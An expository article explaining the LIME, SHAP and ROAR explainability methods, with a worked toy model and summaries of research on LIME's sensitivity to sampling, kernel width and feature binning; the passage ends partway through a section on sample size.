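# LIME, SHAP and ROAR: two ways to explain a black-box prediction and one way to test explanations

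## What LIME, SHAP and ROAR are

LIME, SHAP and ROAR are methods from explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of machine learning that aims to make the behaviour of predictive models understandable to people. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explain a single prediction of a trained model by scoring the input features for their part in it. ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) is used to test methods that rank features by importance, by checking whether a model trained without the top-ranked features becomes less accurate.

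LIME, the oldest of the three, is a way to explain the predictions of any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and showed that LIME belongs to the same mathematical family. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced ROAR, a way to test explanations, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (preprint 2018, published 2019). They tried it on image classifiers, with explanation methods that use a network's gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each pixel changes), so the paper has no ROAR scores for LIME or SHAP.

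### Black boxes, post-hoc explanations and attributions

A predictive model is a function that takes a list of feature values, such as a loan applicant's age and income, and returns an output, such as a probability of default. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if it is proprietary. Deep neural networks tend to be black boxes because of their complexity. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, is one because its owner keeps it secret. For LIME and SHAP, it is enough to define a black-box model as one that the explainer uses only through its inputs and outputs. Even a one-line formula counts if the explainer doesn't use the formula itself. Ribeiro and colleagues call a method that works this way model-agnostic.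 Lundberg and Lee also describe faster variants of SHAP that are not model-agnostic, because they exploit the internal structure of particular model types.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction, produced after training without changing the model. In the *Methods Overview* chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar contrasts this with interpretability by design, where the analyst chooses a model that people can read, such as a logistic regression instead of a random forest. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, and reports that she had not yet found such a decision that required a black box. LIME and SHAP produce post-hoc explanations for people who still use one.

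LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write an attribution as a vector φ(f, x) of d real numbers, where f is the model and x is an input with d features. A positive score means that the feature pushed the output up, and a negative score means that it pushed the output down. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as contributing to the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

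Attribution is only one kind of explanation. An explanation can also be a set of similar past cases, or the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the decision. An attribution also does not identify causes in the world. For example, a headache can raise a model's estimate that a patient has the flu, even though relieving the headache would not cure the flu.

### One prediction or the whole model

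Explanations also differ in scope, with local explanations covering one prediction and global explanations covering the whole model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients in critical care will die. A global method gives age one constant score, while a local method gives age a separate score for each patient. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) treats these as distinct problems. Explaining the model means finding a comprehensible predictor that imitates the black box in general, while explaining an outcome means giving the reasons for a single record, without necessarily explaining the rest of the model's logic.

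LIME and SHAP are local methods, meaning that they explain individual predictions. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a loan application, where an attribution measures how much each feature influenced the decision on that application rather than how much it contributes across all the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a feature can matter globally but be irrelevant near a given input, or the reverse. Analysts also build global summaries from local scores, commonly by averaging the size of a feature's SHAP values over many predictions, but the average hides cases in which the feature behaved differently.

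ROAR also starts from local scores, since the tester needs a ranking of the features in every training and test input. But its results are accuracy figures for the whole dataset. A good ROAR result is therefore evidence about how well an attribution method works on that dataset, but doesn't show whether the explanation given to one loan applicant was right.

### The question behind each method

LIME explains a black box's prediction by fitting a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates the black box near the input in question. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum of a few features, fitted to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the input. The weights are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted such explanations to expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the diagnosis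 to be predicted. A model that relies on the ID number scores well in validation but would fail in use. This fault is hard to see from the predictions alone, but easy to see when "patient ID" appears in the explanation.

SHAP divides the gap between a prediction and a reference prediction among the features. The reference is usually the model's average output, which Lundberg and Lee describe as the prediction one would make without knowing any feature. Each feature's share is its Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory that averages what the feature adds over all the orders in which features can be added. The shares sum exactly to the gap, which LIME's weights are not guaranteed to do.

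ROAR measures how much accuracy a newly trained model loses without the top-ranked features. The tester compares this drop in accuracy with the drop after removing features at random, and a ranking that does no better than random has failed to find the features that matter. LIME and SHAP scores are in the units of the model's output, such as a probability or a sum of money, whereas a ROAR result is in percentage points of accuracy. ROAR uses only the order of the features, so it can't directly check a SHAP score of 0.3.

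### A model small enough to work by hand

A made-up model helps to keep these questions apart. It has five features, A, B, C, D and E, each of which is either 0 or 1, and its output is

f = 12ABC + 5D.

Because ABC is a product, the model adds 12 only when A, B and C are all 1. It adds 5 whenever D is 1. The prediction to explain is f = 12 + 5 = 17, for the input where all five features equal 1.

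An explanation may also depend on the data, so the example needs a distribution. A, B, C and D are independent fair coin flips. E always equals D, but the model's formula does not use E. Only 16 of the 32 possible inputs occur, because D and E never differ.

| Input | Output f | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C all 1, D = 1 | 17 | 1/16 |
| A, B and C all 1, D = 0 | 12 | 1/16 |
| At least one of A, B, C is 0, D = 1 | 5 | 7/16 |
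| At least one of A, B, C is 0, D = 0 | 0 | 7/16 |

The average output over the data is 4, so SHAP divides a gap of 17 − 4 = 13 among the features when it uses that average as the baseline. If the baseline is instead the input in which every feature is 0, the gap is 17. Local scores often don't apply to other inputs. In this model, switching B to 0 at the all-ones input lowers the output from 17 to 5, but switching B has no effect at any input where A is already 0.

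### Why there is usually no ground truth

Unlike a classifier's predictions, attributions have no recorded labels to be checked against. Hooker and colleagues note that if we knew what was important to the model, we would not need to estimate it. Evaluators who work with real data therefore have to rely on substitutes, chiefly removal tests such as ROAR and human judgement. Haufe and colleagues point out that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a real pattern that nobody knew about, or accept a wrong one because it sounds plausible.

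Opening the black box would only partly settle which attribution is correct. We can see everything in the small model, but the scores for A, B and C are still undetermined. Switching off any one of the three features alone lowers the output by 12. Those losses add up to 36, although the three together contribute only 12. We need a rule for dividing the 12 among the features, and the formula doesn't contain one. This is why Sarpong and Commey hold that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each is correct relative to its own assumptions about what to compare and how to divide.

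Haufe and colleagues object that Ribeiro and colleagues never define which features LIME ought to highlight, so the algorithm defines importance and cannot be wrong by that definition. The objection applies less directly to SHAP, because Lundberg and Lee state properties that scores should have and prove that only one set of scores has them all, for a fixed way of treating absent features. But Haufe and colleagues regard these axioms as sanity checks that constrain how scores behave without establishing that the scores give a doctor or a regulator the information they need.

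Any simplified explanation also has limited fidelity. Rudin argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary, so every explanation of a true black box must be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues concede nearly the same point when they propose LIME, and ask only that an explanation be faithful near the input being explained. Whether a local explanation is good enough therefore depends on how faithful it is, which has to be measured.

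Some attributions are still better than others. In the small model, E has no effect on the output, so an explanation of the formula that credits E is wrong. Researchers can get partial ground truth in the same way, by building a model or dataset in which they know which features matter. They then usually know which features deserve credit, but much less often how much each deserves.

### Important to the model, informative in the data

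The verdict on E changes if the question is about the data rather than the model. E always equals D, so it carries the same information about an outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) separates two senses in which a feature can be informative: it may help to predict the target on its own, or it may still help when all the other features are known. E is as informative as D in the first sense. In the second sense neither is informative, because each adds nothing once the other is known. D and E are therefore indistinguishable in the data, although the model uses D and not E.

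Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show the same split with health records in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but did not include body mass index as an input. One version of Shapley values, which breaks the correlations between features, gave body mass index a score of zero. Another version, which keeps those correlations, gave it a nonzero score.

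According to Chen and colleagues, the choice between the two versions depends on the use. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to. When Chen and colleagues tested both versions on loan records, the predicted risk of default fell much faster when they reset the features ranked highest by the link-breaking version than when they used the correlation-following ranking. This result is close to inevitable, because changing a feature the model doesn't use cannot change its output. A biologist looking for genes that govern the response to a drug cares little about one fitted model. In a second test, Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, then fitted a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. The correlation-following scores recovered more of the 40 genes than the link-breaking scores did.

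Confusing the two readings can do harm. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation can use race to predict the scores well even if the secret formula never uses it. Rudin argues that a good approximation does not prove that COMPAS uses the same features, but she does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores race.

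Conversely, a model may need a feature that is uninformative on its own, which statisticians call a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure shifts with age, a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. In their simplest version, X₁ = Y − X₂, with X₂ independent of the target Y, so the best model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. Haufe and colleagues report proofs that LIME and the common forms of SHAP give such features non-zero scores. These scores seem right as a description of the model's arithmetic, because changing X₂ while holding X₁ fixed changes the output. But a reader would be wrong to infer from them that age is associated with the disease.

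ROAR falls on the data side of this divide because it measures the accuracy of a retrained model, not the original. In the small example, a model retrained without D can learn the same thing from E and lose no accuracy, even though the original model depended on D. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the one whose features were ranked, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of an input is removed.

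## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

LIME fits a simple surrogate model to the black box's outputs on thousands of altered copies of one input, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The steps below follow the version Ribeiro and colleagues describe. The software most analysts can install differs from it in several ways, most of all for tabular data.

### Turning an input into on/off parts

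The features a model uses often mean nothing to a reader. A text classifier may use word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that stand for words, and an image classifier uses three colour values for each pixel. LIME therefore starts by translating the input x, a list of d numbers, into an interpretable representation x′, a list of d′ zeros and ones that records which recognisable parts of the input are present. These parts are words in a document or superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels) in an image.

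The choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of particular patches can't explain the label.

### Sampling and querying

LIME next draws N random variations on x′. For each one, it randomly picks how many parts to keep, and then which parts. The result, z′, is a copy of x′ with some of the 1s changed to 0s. The black box cannot take z′ as input, so LIME converts it into an ordinary input z, such as the document with some words removed or the photograph with some patches greyed out. It then runs the black box on z and records the output f(z).

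For a classifier, f(z) is the probability of one class, so LIME explains each class separately. For one photograph, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. The guitar was acoustic. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which Ribeiro and colleagues considered a reasonable source of the mistake.

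The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the number of samples, N, and the speed of the black box, but not on the size of the dataset. With N = 5,000, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from the Inception network took about ten minutes.

### The objective

LIME's explanation of the prediction for x, written ξ(x), is the solution of a minimisation problem:

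ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black box, and g is a candidate surrogate from G, the family LIME can choose from. L measures how badly g approximates f near x, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is. G can contain decision trees or lists of rules, and for a tree, Ω could be its depth. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models, g(z′) = w · z′, which have one weight for each part and add up the weights of the parts that are present.

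The loss L is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the samples:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The kernel πₓ sets the weight of each sample:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the original input x and the altered sample z. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers, and ordinary straight-line distance for images. The width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A sample identical to x has weight 1, one at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02. The choice of σ therefore determines what "local" means in LIME, and a different choice can give a different explanation.

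The complexity term is a hard limit on length:

Ω(g) = ∞ · 1[ ‖w‖₀ > K ]

The symbol ‖w‖₀ stands for the number of non-zero weights. The penalty is zero if the surrogate uses at most K parts, and infinite if it uses more. K is the number of parts a reader can be expected to take in. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten patches for the guitar photograph and suggest that K could vary with the user.

### Selecting K parts and fitting their weights

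To solve this problem exactly, LIME would have to compare every possible set of K parts. A document with 100 different words has about 17 trillion sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a two-stage approximation they call K-Lasso.

The first stage selects the parts using Lasso, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. A strong enough penalty forces every weight to zero. As the penalty weakens, parts enter the model one after another, beginning with those that best account for the outputs, and LIME keeps the first K. Because Lasso also shrinks the weights of the parts it keeps, the second stage drops the penalty and refits those K parts by weighted least squares. The resulting coefficients are the explanation.

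A coefficient of 0.14 on a word means that the surrogate's estimate of the class probability is 0.14 higher with the word than without it. The coefficient describes the black box only as well as the surrogate fits it near x. If the black box is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no short weighted sum that fits it well. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME can estimate how well the surrogate fits from the samples it already has, and they recommend showing that estimate to the user.

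### LIME on the small model

The model f = 12ABC + 5D shows what a linear fit does with a product. The prediction to explain is again 17, for the input where all five features equal 1. An absent feature takes the value 0. Five features have only 32 on/off patterns, so we can use each one once instead of sampling. We give every pattern the same weight, as an infinitely wide kernel would, and set no limit K.

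Because each feature is on in half of the patterns, independently of the others, its least-squares weight is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off. When A is on, B and C are both on in a quarter of those patterns, so the product contributes 12/4 = 3 on average, compared with 0 when A is off. The term 5D contributes 2.5 on average in both cases, so the weight of A is 5.5 − 2.5 = 3. B and C get 3 by the same calculation, D gets 5, and E gets 0.

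These fits also include an intercept, a constant that the surrogate adds to every prediction. The average output over the 32 patterns is 4. The weights add up to 14 and each feature is on half the time, so they contribute 7 on average, and the intercept must be 4 − 7 = −3. The surrogate is

g = −3 + 3A + 3B + 3C + 5D + 0E.

At the input we wanted to explain, g = −3 + 14 = 11, whereas the model's output is 17. The surrogate reproduces the term 5D exactly, so all of the error comes from the product:

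| How many of A, B and C are on | Patterns | Model's 12ABC | Surrogate's −3 + 3(A + B + C) | Model minus surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The product stays at 0 until all three features are on, then jumps to 12. In a weighted sum, each feature adds the same amount whether or not the others are on, so the sum cannot reproduce the jump. Least squares minimizes the total error across all 32 patterns, and the input being explained is only one of them. LIME's objective doesn't require the sum to match the prediction for that input. A narrower kernel would give the input more influence but still wouldn't force an exact match.

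We could require the surrogate to match the model's output of 17 at the input, but this would raise its average squared error from 9 to 15. The best surrogate that meets this condition has weights of 5 each for A, B and C, 7 for D and 2 for E, with an intercept of −7. It also gives weight to E, which the model does not use.

The weight of 3 for A is much smaller than the drop of 12 from switching A off at the input, because LIME averages over all the patterns, and A has no effect in three quarters of them. LIME therefore ranks D above A, B and C, although their product supplies 12 of the 17. With a limit of K = 1, it would list D alone. Users can get some warning of this from the fit statistic, since the surrogate accounts for 59% of the variance in the model's outputs.

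The zero for E is correct, but LIME gets it by using inputs that never occur. D and E are always equal in the data, yet they differ in half of the 32 patterns. Without those 16 patterns, least squares could not determine separate weights for D and E.

### The newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from 20 newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. The classifier labeled 94% of held-out messages correctly. But when they used LIME to explain its prediction for one message, the words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject.

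The training data shows why the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training messages. Of the messages containing it, 99% belong to the atheism class. The word comes from the message headers, and the held-out messages have the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them could not reveal the problem. Removing the headers was not enough to fix it, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

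An explanation of one message cannot establish that the whole classifier is unsound. Here, it gave Ribeiro and colleagues a word to look up, and the word counts showed that the fault was widespread. They also independently checked the same classifier on a new collection of 1,638 web pages, half about each subject. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### SP-LIME: choosing which explanations to read

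A person judging a whole model has time to read only a few explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME (submodular pick), a procedure that selects B of them. It runs LIME on many inputs and puts the sizes of the weights in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each part. The importance of a part is the square root of its column total, so a word that matters in many documents scores highly. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of all the parts that appear in at least one of them. SP-LIME builds its set one explanation at a time, always adding the one that increases coverage the most. An explanation that only repeats words already covered adds nothing, so the selected explanations tend to cover different words. Finding the best possible set is computationally intractable, but this method always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best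 possible coverage. The procedure is harder to apply to images, because the third patch of one photograph does not correspond to the third patch of another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left that case for later work.

### Text, images and tables in the software

The worked examples in the 2016 paper use text and images. The Python package *lime* also handles tables, the usual form of data in lending and medicine. piwheels, an index of Python software, lists version 0.2.0.1 from June 2020 as the package's latest release.

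The LIME package departs from the paper in the fitting stage for all three kinds of data. According to its documentation, Lasso is available for selecting parts but is not the default. For explanations of up to six parts, the package adds parts one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. For longer explanations, it fits all the parts at once and keeps those with the largest weights. The final fit is a ridge regression, which shrinks the weights slightly, and includes an intercept. The package also measures distance between the on/off lists instead of the original inputs, and its kernel, exp(−D²/2σ²), is the square root of the paper's.

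The defaults for sampling differ by type of data:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part that is on | The word is present | The patch is unchanged | The value is in the same bin or category as the original |
| A part that is off | No copy of the word remains | The patch has its own average colour | The value is in a different bin or category |
| Random choice | How many words to remove, then which | A coin flip for each patch | A bin or category for each column, at its frequency in the training data |
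| Distance | Cosine, times 100 | Cosine | Straight-line |
| Kernel width σ | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The text version is closest to the paper. By default it removes every occurrence of a word, which suits a classifier that ignores word order. If order matters, the analyst can treat each position as a separate part, and the package then replaces the removed word with a dummy word to keep the others in place. The kernel has a strong effect here, giving a weight of 0.50 to a copy that has lost half of its words and 0.02 to one that has lost nine tenths.

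For images, the package keeps each patch independently with probability 1/2, whereas the procedure in the paper first draws the number of patches to keep. The package therefore rarely produces samples close to the original image. If a photograph has 100 patches, about 95% of the samples keep between 40 and 60 of them, so the surrogate learns mostly from pictures with about half their patches missing.

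Tables need a different approach because a number such as an income can't be switched off. The package therefore also needs the training data, which it uses to divide each numeric column at the quartiles into four bins, each holding about a quarter of the values. Suppose an applicant earns 28,000 and the second income bin runs from 20,000 to 30,000. For each sample, the package picks one of the four bins at random, then draws an income from inside that bin and passes it to the model. The surrogate receives a 1 if the bin is the applicant's own and a 0 otherwise, so a 1 means only that the income lies between 20,000 and 30,000. The package samples each column separately, so it can combine an income and an age that never occur together in the data.

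This changes the meaning of the weights. The income weight compares the applicant's bin with the average of the other three, so its sign may not show whether a higher income raises or lowers the prediction. Suppose the model's output averages 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four bins, from lowest to highest income. An applicant in the top bin gets an income weight of 4 − 2 = 2. An applicant in the second bin gets 2 − 2.67 = −0.67, but this negative weight doesn't mean that earning more would hurt the application, since the average output rises from each bin to the next.

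If an analyst turns the binning off, the weights describe slopes. By default, the package still draws each numeric column from a normal distribution centred on the column's average in the training data. The documentation lists an option to centre the samples on the applicant's values instead.

With or without binning, only the kernel makes LIME's default version for tables local, and its effect is weak when columns are binned or categorical. A sample that differs from the input in every column still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for the input itself. If we give the small model to the package as five categorical columns, the default kernel raises the surrogate's weights for A, B and C from 3 to only about 3.6, and the surrogate's prediction from 11 to about 11.8.

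Garreau (2020) shows mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the default table version, without its feature-selection step, has two useful guarantees. It recovers the important coefficients when the black box is linear, and it ignores inputs that the black box does not use. The small model is consistent with the second guarantee, since E gets a weight of 0 under both equal weights and the default kernel. The first guarantee does not cover the product ABC, where the size of the weights depends on which samples LIME draws and how it weights them.

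## Why LIME's answer depends on its settings

Two analysts can run LIME on the same prediction of the same model and get different explanations. LIME randomly generates new altered copies of the input on every run, so the explanations can differ by chance. The analysts may also have chosen different kernel widths, which determine how much the more distant copies count, or divided the input into different parts.

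### Random sampling

Sampling noise harms LIME's explanations most during feature selection, because a slight change in the samples can swap one feature for another. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, show this with a noise-free formula, y = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃. They repeatedly drew 1,000 random inputs and recorded the order in which Lasso admitted the variables. In about 20% of the runs, x₃ entered before x₂ despite its smaller coefficient. An explanation limited to two features would have left out x₂ in those runs.

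Zhou and colleagues measured the agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two lists share by the number of different features in both lists combined. Identical lists score 1, and two top-five lists that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. They ran LIME 20 times, with 1,000 samples per run, on each of 50 test cases from two medical datasets. For a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements, the average index was 0.90 for the top feature and 0.80 for the top five. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at each of 24 time steps), the averages were 0.54 and 0.34. At 0.34, two top-five lists share only two or three features.

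LIME is not always this unstable. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran it 100 times on a message that a classifier had to assign to either an electronics or a cryptography newsgroup. The words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" appeared consistently in the explanations. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, explained a random forest that predicts income from 12 features, using 5,000 samples, the package's default for tabular data. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944, where 1 means identical rankings, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Patel had LIME return all 12 features, which avoids the feature-selection step.

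S-LIME, the remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, replaces the fixed number of samples with a statistical test. Before admitting a feature, it compares the two leading candidates and estimates how likely a fresh set of samples would be to reverse their order. If the lead is not statistically significant, S-LIME calculates how many samples it needs:

n′ = n × (required z-score / observed z-score)²

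Suppose 1,000 samples give a z-score of 0.8 and the test requires 1.645. S-LIME then draws about 4,200 samples and starts again, repeating this until it reaches a decision or a preset cap. With a cap of 100,000, the index for the top five features on the sepsis data rose from 0.34 to 0.99. On the tumour data, with a cap of 10,000, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.84.

S-LIME needs more queries to the black box, up to 100 times as many on the sepsis data as in the ordinary LIME runs. It tests only which features enter and in what order, so it doesn't directly control the error in their weights. It also can't break an exact tie. In the small model f = 12ABC + 5D, the features A, B and C are interchangeable. If we asked S-LIME for two features at the default kernel width, it would choose D, then draw samples up to the cap and pick one of the other three by chance.

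### Kernel width

The small model lets us study the kernel without sampling noise. When all 32 on/off patterns were weighted equally, LIME gave A, B and C a coefficient of 3 each, D a coefficient of 5 and E a coefficient of 0.

Now suppose the kernel is so narrow that only the original input and the five copies with one feature removed influence the fit. The model's output is 17 for the original, 5 when A, B or C is removed, 12 when D is removed, and 17 when E is removed. A surrogate with five weights and an intercept can match these six outputs exactly, so each weight equals the drop in output from removing that feature. The weights for A through E are 12, 12, 12, 5 and 0, with an intercept of −24. D falls from first place to fourth, although the model and the prediction have not changed.

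We can also calculate what happens between these extremes. For categorical columns, the package gives a copy with k features removed a weight of exp(−k/2σ²). This has the same effect as keeping each feature independently with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/2σ²))

and then weighting all the copies equally. A affects the output only when B and C are both on, which has probability p², so its weight is 12p². The weight of D is 5 at every width.

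| Kernel width σ | Weight of a copy missing one feature | Surrogate's weight for A, B and C (each) | Surrogate's weight for D | Weighted variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | 3.0 | 5 | 59% |
| 1.68 (package default) | 0.84 | 3.6 | 5 | 61% |
| 1.00 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 5 | 66% |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 9.3 | 5 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 12.0 | 5 | Nearly 100% |

The ranking changes at a width of about 0.91, a little over half the default. The surrogate fits better as the kernel narrows, but a better fit doesn't make 12 the correct weight for A. A narrow kernel measures the effect of removing one feature and keeping the rest, which suits someone who wants to know which single change would alter the prediction. A wide kernel averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others.

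Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in a trained model. They generated data with eight features, used a decision tree to divide it into six groups, and let a different set of three features determine the label in each group. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME on one point from each group. In several groups, LIME mostly selected the features that the tree used to form the groups, instead of the ones that determined the label there. When they drew the altered copies for one of these points from a distribution a tenth as wide, LIME selected the three correct features. Like the kernel, the spread of the copies controls how local the explanation is.

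There is no accepted rule for choosing the width. *Green LIME* (2025) advises a small width for highly non-linear models, but concedes that a reasonable width is difficult or impossible to specify when the shape of the model is unclear. This is usually the case with a black box. Visani, Bagli and Chesani proposed an automatic search for a width that balances the stability of the explanation against how well the surrogate fits. Zhou and colleagues object that the search doesn't improve stability at any given width. The width it finds may also not suit the user's question.

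### Narrow kernels and wasted samples

A narrow kernel can also make sampling noise worse, because few random copies fall close to the original. If an image has 20 patches and LIME keeps each with probability 1/2, only about one copy in 50,000 keeps at least 19 of them. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) trace LIME's instability to this problem in *GLIME*. In their formula, with a width of 0.25, a copy missing one patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a copy missing half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The weighted errors become so small that the ridge penalty dominates the fit and pushes the surrogate's coefficients towards zero.

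Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the kernel into the sampling. It keeps each patch with a high probability, as in the calculation for the small model, and gives all copies equal weight. They prove that it converges to the same explanation as LIME. They tested both methods on 100 photographs with ten random seeds each. At a width of 0.25, the Jaccard index for LIME's top 20 patches was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, whereas GLIME-Binomial gave stable explanations with 200 to 400.

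The result at this width is weaker than it looks. By the published formula, GLIME-Binomial would remove a given patch about once in nine million draws, so 400 copies of a 20-patch image would almost certainly all be intact. Runs that use only the intact image will agree, but they provide no information about the patches. The comparison is more informative at larger widths, where Tan and colleagues still find that GLIME-Binomial needs fewer samples.

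Their formula also uses straight-line distance, while the package uses cosine distance. With cosine distance and the same width of 0.25, an image that has lost half its patches keeps a weight of about 0.50, as a text does. The tiny weights therefore occur with very narrow kernels, not with the package's default settings.

GLIME-Binomial makes the weights settle faster at a given width, but the user still has to choose the width. Another variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of removing patches. This keeps the copies close to the original, and the user doesn't have to choose a replacement for missing patches. But the explanation then describes how the model responds to slight changes rather than to the absence of a patch.

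### How an important feature can vanish

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived a formula for the weights that LIME gives a linear model of tabular data. They assume normally distributed features, divide each one into four bins, and fit the surrogate without a penalty. If aⱼ is the model's slope for feature j, their result for its weight βⱼ can be rearranged as

βⱼ = aⱼ × (mean inside the bin − mean outside the bin)

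Both means are kernel-weighted averages of feature j over the altered copies, and "the bin" is the bin that contains the input's value of feature j.

The size of these weights is hard to interpret. Garreau and von Luxburg tested f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight other features that had no effect. The two slopes are equal in size, but the formula gives weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 because the two values are at different positions within their bins. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the weight of x₂ fell to zero.

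A feature vanishes in this way when its two means are equal, however steep its slope is. This can happen if the midpoint of the bin, c, lies between the input's value xⱼ and the column's average μⱼ. The critical width ν is then given by

ν² = s² × (xⱼ − c) / (c − μⱼ)

where s is the standard deviation of the column. Suppose a model's output is 10 times an applicant's income, measured in standard deviations from the average. The applicant's income is 0.5, in a bin that runs from 0 to 0.67. Income gets a weight of 1.3 at a width of 1, a weight of 0 at a width of about 0.69, and a weight of −1.1 at a width of 0.5. An analyst using the narrowest of these kernels could conclude that the applicant's income counted against them, when the opposite is true.

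This calculation uses the distance between actual feature values. By default, the package compares only the on/off lists, so all incomes within a bin count equally. For a linear model, the width then cancels out of the formula, and our applicant would get a weight of about 4.3 at any width. However, Garreau reports that the default version can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into regions, as decision trees do.

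### The choice of parts

Dividing the same input into different parts can also change the ranking. Suppose we treat A, B and C in the small model as a single part, so that they are all present or all absent. The model is then linear in its parts, so the group gets a weight of 12 and D gets 5, whatever the kernel width. If we group only A and B, and weight all patterns equally, the pair gets 6, C gets 6 and D gets 5. D can therefore come first, second or third without any change to the kernel. Segmenting a photograph into patches involves similar choices, such as whether to treat a guitar's neck as one patch or several.

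For tables, the choice of bins has a similar effect. With the package's default distance, the applicant's income had a weight of about 4.3 when we split the column at its quartiles. When we split it only at the median, the weight rose to about 16, because LIME was then comparing everyone above the median with everyone below it.

Patel measured a related effect by grouping ages into bins before passing them to an already trained model, with LIME's own binning switched off. With three bins of equal width, LIME's weight for age changed 3.2 times as much as it did between two runs on the original data. With three bins split at quantiles, the change was 1.15 times the run-to-run variation, and with five or ten bins it was no larger than that variation. The results suggest that coarse bins affect LIME's explanation more than fine ones do, at least for age, but the evidence is indirect because the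 binning also changed the model's input.

Fit statistics can't determine which parts to use. When Patel switched on LIME's own binning, the median share of variance that the surrogate explained rose from 0.545 to 0.623 for the original data. But the weights also changed meaning, from slopes to comparisons between bins.

Neither S-LIME nor GLIME-Binomial determines how the input is divided into parts. An analyst can repeat the explanation with another reasonable set of parts and rely only on conclusions that hold for both, though this requires a new round of queries. Patel also recommends comparing any change in the explanation with the variation from rerunning LIME with the same parts, which requires only additional random seeds.

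### What more samples can and cannot fix

Drawing more samples makes LIME's explanations more stable by reducing the sampling noise in the weights. In Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes four times as many queries.

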